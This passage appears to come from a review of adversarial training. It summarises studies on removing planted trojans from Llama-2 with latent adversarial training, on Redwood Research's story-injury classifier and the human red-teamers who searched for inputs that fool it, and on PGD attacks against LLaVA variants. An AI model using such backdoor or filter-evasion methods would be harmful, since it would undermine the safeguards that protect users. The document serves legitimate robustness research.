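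Many points in this ball correspond to no input, since f cannot produce every pattern of activations. Casper and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because training then covers states that no known prompt reaches. They also limit each change to the range of activations in the current batch, so that the search avoids irrelevant states. But a real prompt can move the activations by more than ε, so a guarantee for the ball would apply to a set of prompts only if someone showed that all their activations lie inside it. Nobody has done this for a useful set. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a latent perturbation is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way.

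They used training data to plant trojans in a model, which are hidden responses that a particular trigger sets off. They then trained the model further on clean data and measured how well this removed the trojans. On ImageNet, latent training gave better combinations of clean accuracy and robustness than pixel training, both against trojans and against 18 kinds of attack not used in training. Pixel training often left the network more vulnerable to those attacks than before.

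Results for language models were mixed. In Llama-2-7b-chat, latent adversarial training removed trojans more effectively than embedding-space adversarial training on one dataset and less effectively on another, though the trojans were the same. In some runs, both methods strengthened the trojans. Casper and colleagues found that latent adversarial training was sensitive to the choice of layer. They did not test resistance to prompts designed to defeat refusals.

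Their attack raised the loss without a specific target. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a 2024 successor that aims the perturbations at particular harmful behaviours, as Xhonneux and colleagues do with embeddings.

### High reliability without a ball

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried adversarial training without a measure of distance. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) wanted a system that continues a story without injuring any character. A language model proposed the next sentence after a three-sentence excerpt, and a classifier with 304 million parameters rejected proposals it labelled injurious. An adversarial example was any text that people considered injurious but the classifier accepted.

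With no ball to search, the attackers were mostly people. Ziegler and colleagues ran three rounds and trained on the results of each:

1. Contractors wrote injurious passages that fooled the classifier, which produced 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased these passages, which produced another 12,514.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements, which produced 4,904.

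The counts include passages that turned out to be harmless. The classifier was also so cautious that it rejected any sentence with a score above about 0.2%, including about a quarter of the harmless ones. This barely affected the quality of the stories, because the language model could propose another sentence. A filter for users' questions can't replace a question it rejects.

The final classifier and the classifier without adversarial training each missed two of the 2,447 injurious passages in a fresh set of 100,033. With so few misses, the true miss rate for either could be as high as about 0.3%, and the test could not show whether adversarial training had helped on ordinary text.

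The difference appeared only when people searched for failures. Adversarial training raised the average time to find one from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool, and from 20 to 44 without it. The failures also seemed less blatant, though this is based on one researcher's ratings of ten passages per classifier. Ziegler and colleagues could still construct more blatant ones, using different strategies from the contractors'. Even with a miss rate near one in a thousand on ordinary text, the adversarially trained classifier had failures that a contractor using the tool could find in under half an hour on average. Image classifiers show the same gap between random and chosen inputs.

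The time searchers take to find a failure is a sensible measure when there is no set of inputs over which to compute robust accuracy, but it depends on their skill and tools. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, a September 2022 post for Redwood, dmz writes that the team originally aimed to build a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injurious sentence. According to dmz, the project did not reach this goal, and success would probably have required new robustness techniques.

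### Vision-language models

For models that accept images as well as text, the pixel ball still applies to the image. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images. The original had no adversarial training. FARE has an image encoder adversarially fine-tuned at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. Delta2 was adversarially trained at 8/255, both when its encoder learned from web images and when the whole model learned to follow instructions. On VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, their accuracies under attack were 0%, 23% and 61%, respectively.

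The three models also classified 200 images from Attack-Bard, a collection of pictures altered by up to 16/255 to fool other models. Each question had 30 possible answers:

| Model | Unmodified images | Altered images | Altered images, with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE | 61.5% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2 | 62.0% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

The alterations had no net effect on Delta2's accuracy. This result is good but limited, because whoever made the pictures had no access to the model. A stronger test used PGD, with full access to each model, to try to make it give a chosen wrong answer about an object's shape, colour or texture. Over twelve combinations of image and question at 16/255, PGD needed about six steps to succeed against LLaVA and 19 against FARE, but 100 steps were not enough against Delta2. At 64/255, PGD also succeeded against Delta2,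 after 25 steps on average.

The radius partly explains that last result. At 64/255, each colour value can change by up to a quarter of its range. When the target answer for a picture of a football was "Cube", PGD made the ball look visibly cubic, so Delta2's answer matched the altered picture.

McDonald and colleagues mainly tested whether extra computation at the time of use makes models more robust. Earlier work had found that longer reasoning helped against many text attacks, but less against gradient-based attacks and altered images. They argue that extra computation helps only models that are already fairly robust. When they repeated, five times, an instruction to trust the text over the picture, the average number of PGD steps needed at 64/255 rose from 25 to 63 for Delta2, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 for LLaVA. This supports their argument, although 63 steps would hardly hinder an attacker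 more than 25. The Attack-Bard results are weaker support, because reasoning added 6.5 points for LLaVA and 9.5 for FARE, a difference that could easily be chance with 200 images.

Using a larger model did not make up for a lack of adversarial training. On a harder version of the same test, with 1,000 possible answers, models with 72 and 90 billion parameters scored 18% and 27.5% on the altered images, even with step-by-step reasoning. All these results cover only changes to the image, but a user who can alter the image can usually write the text of the prompt too.
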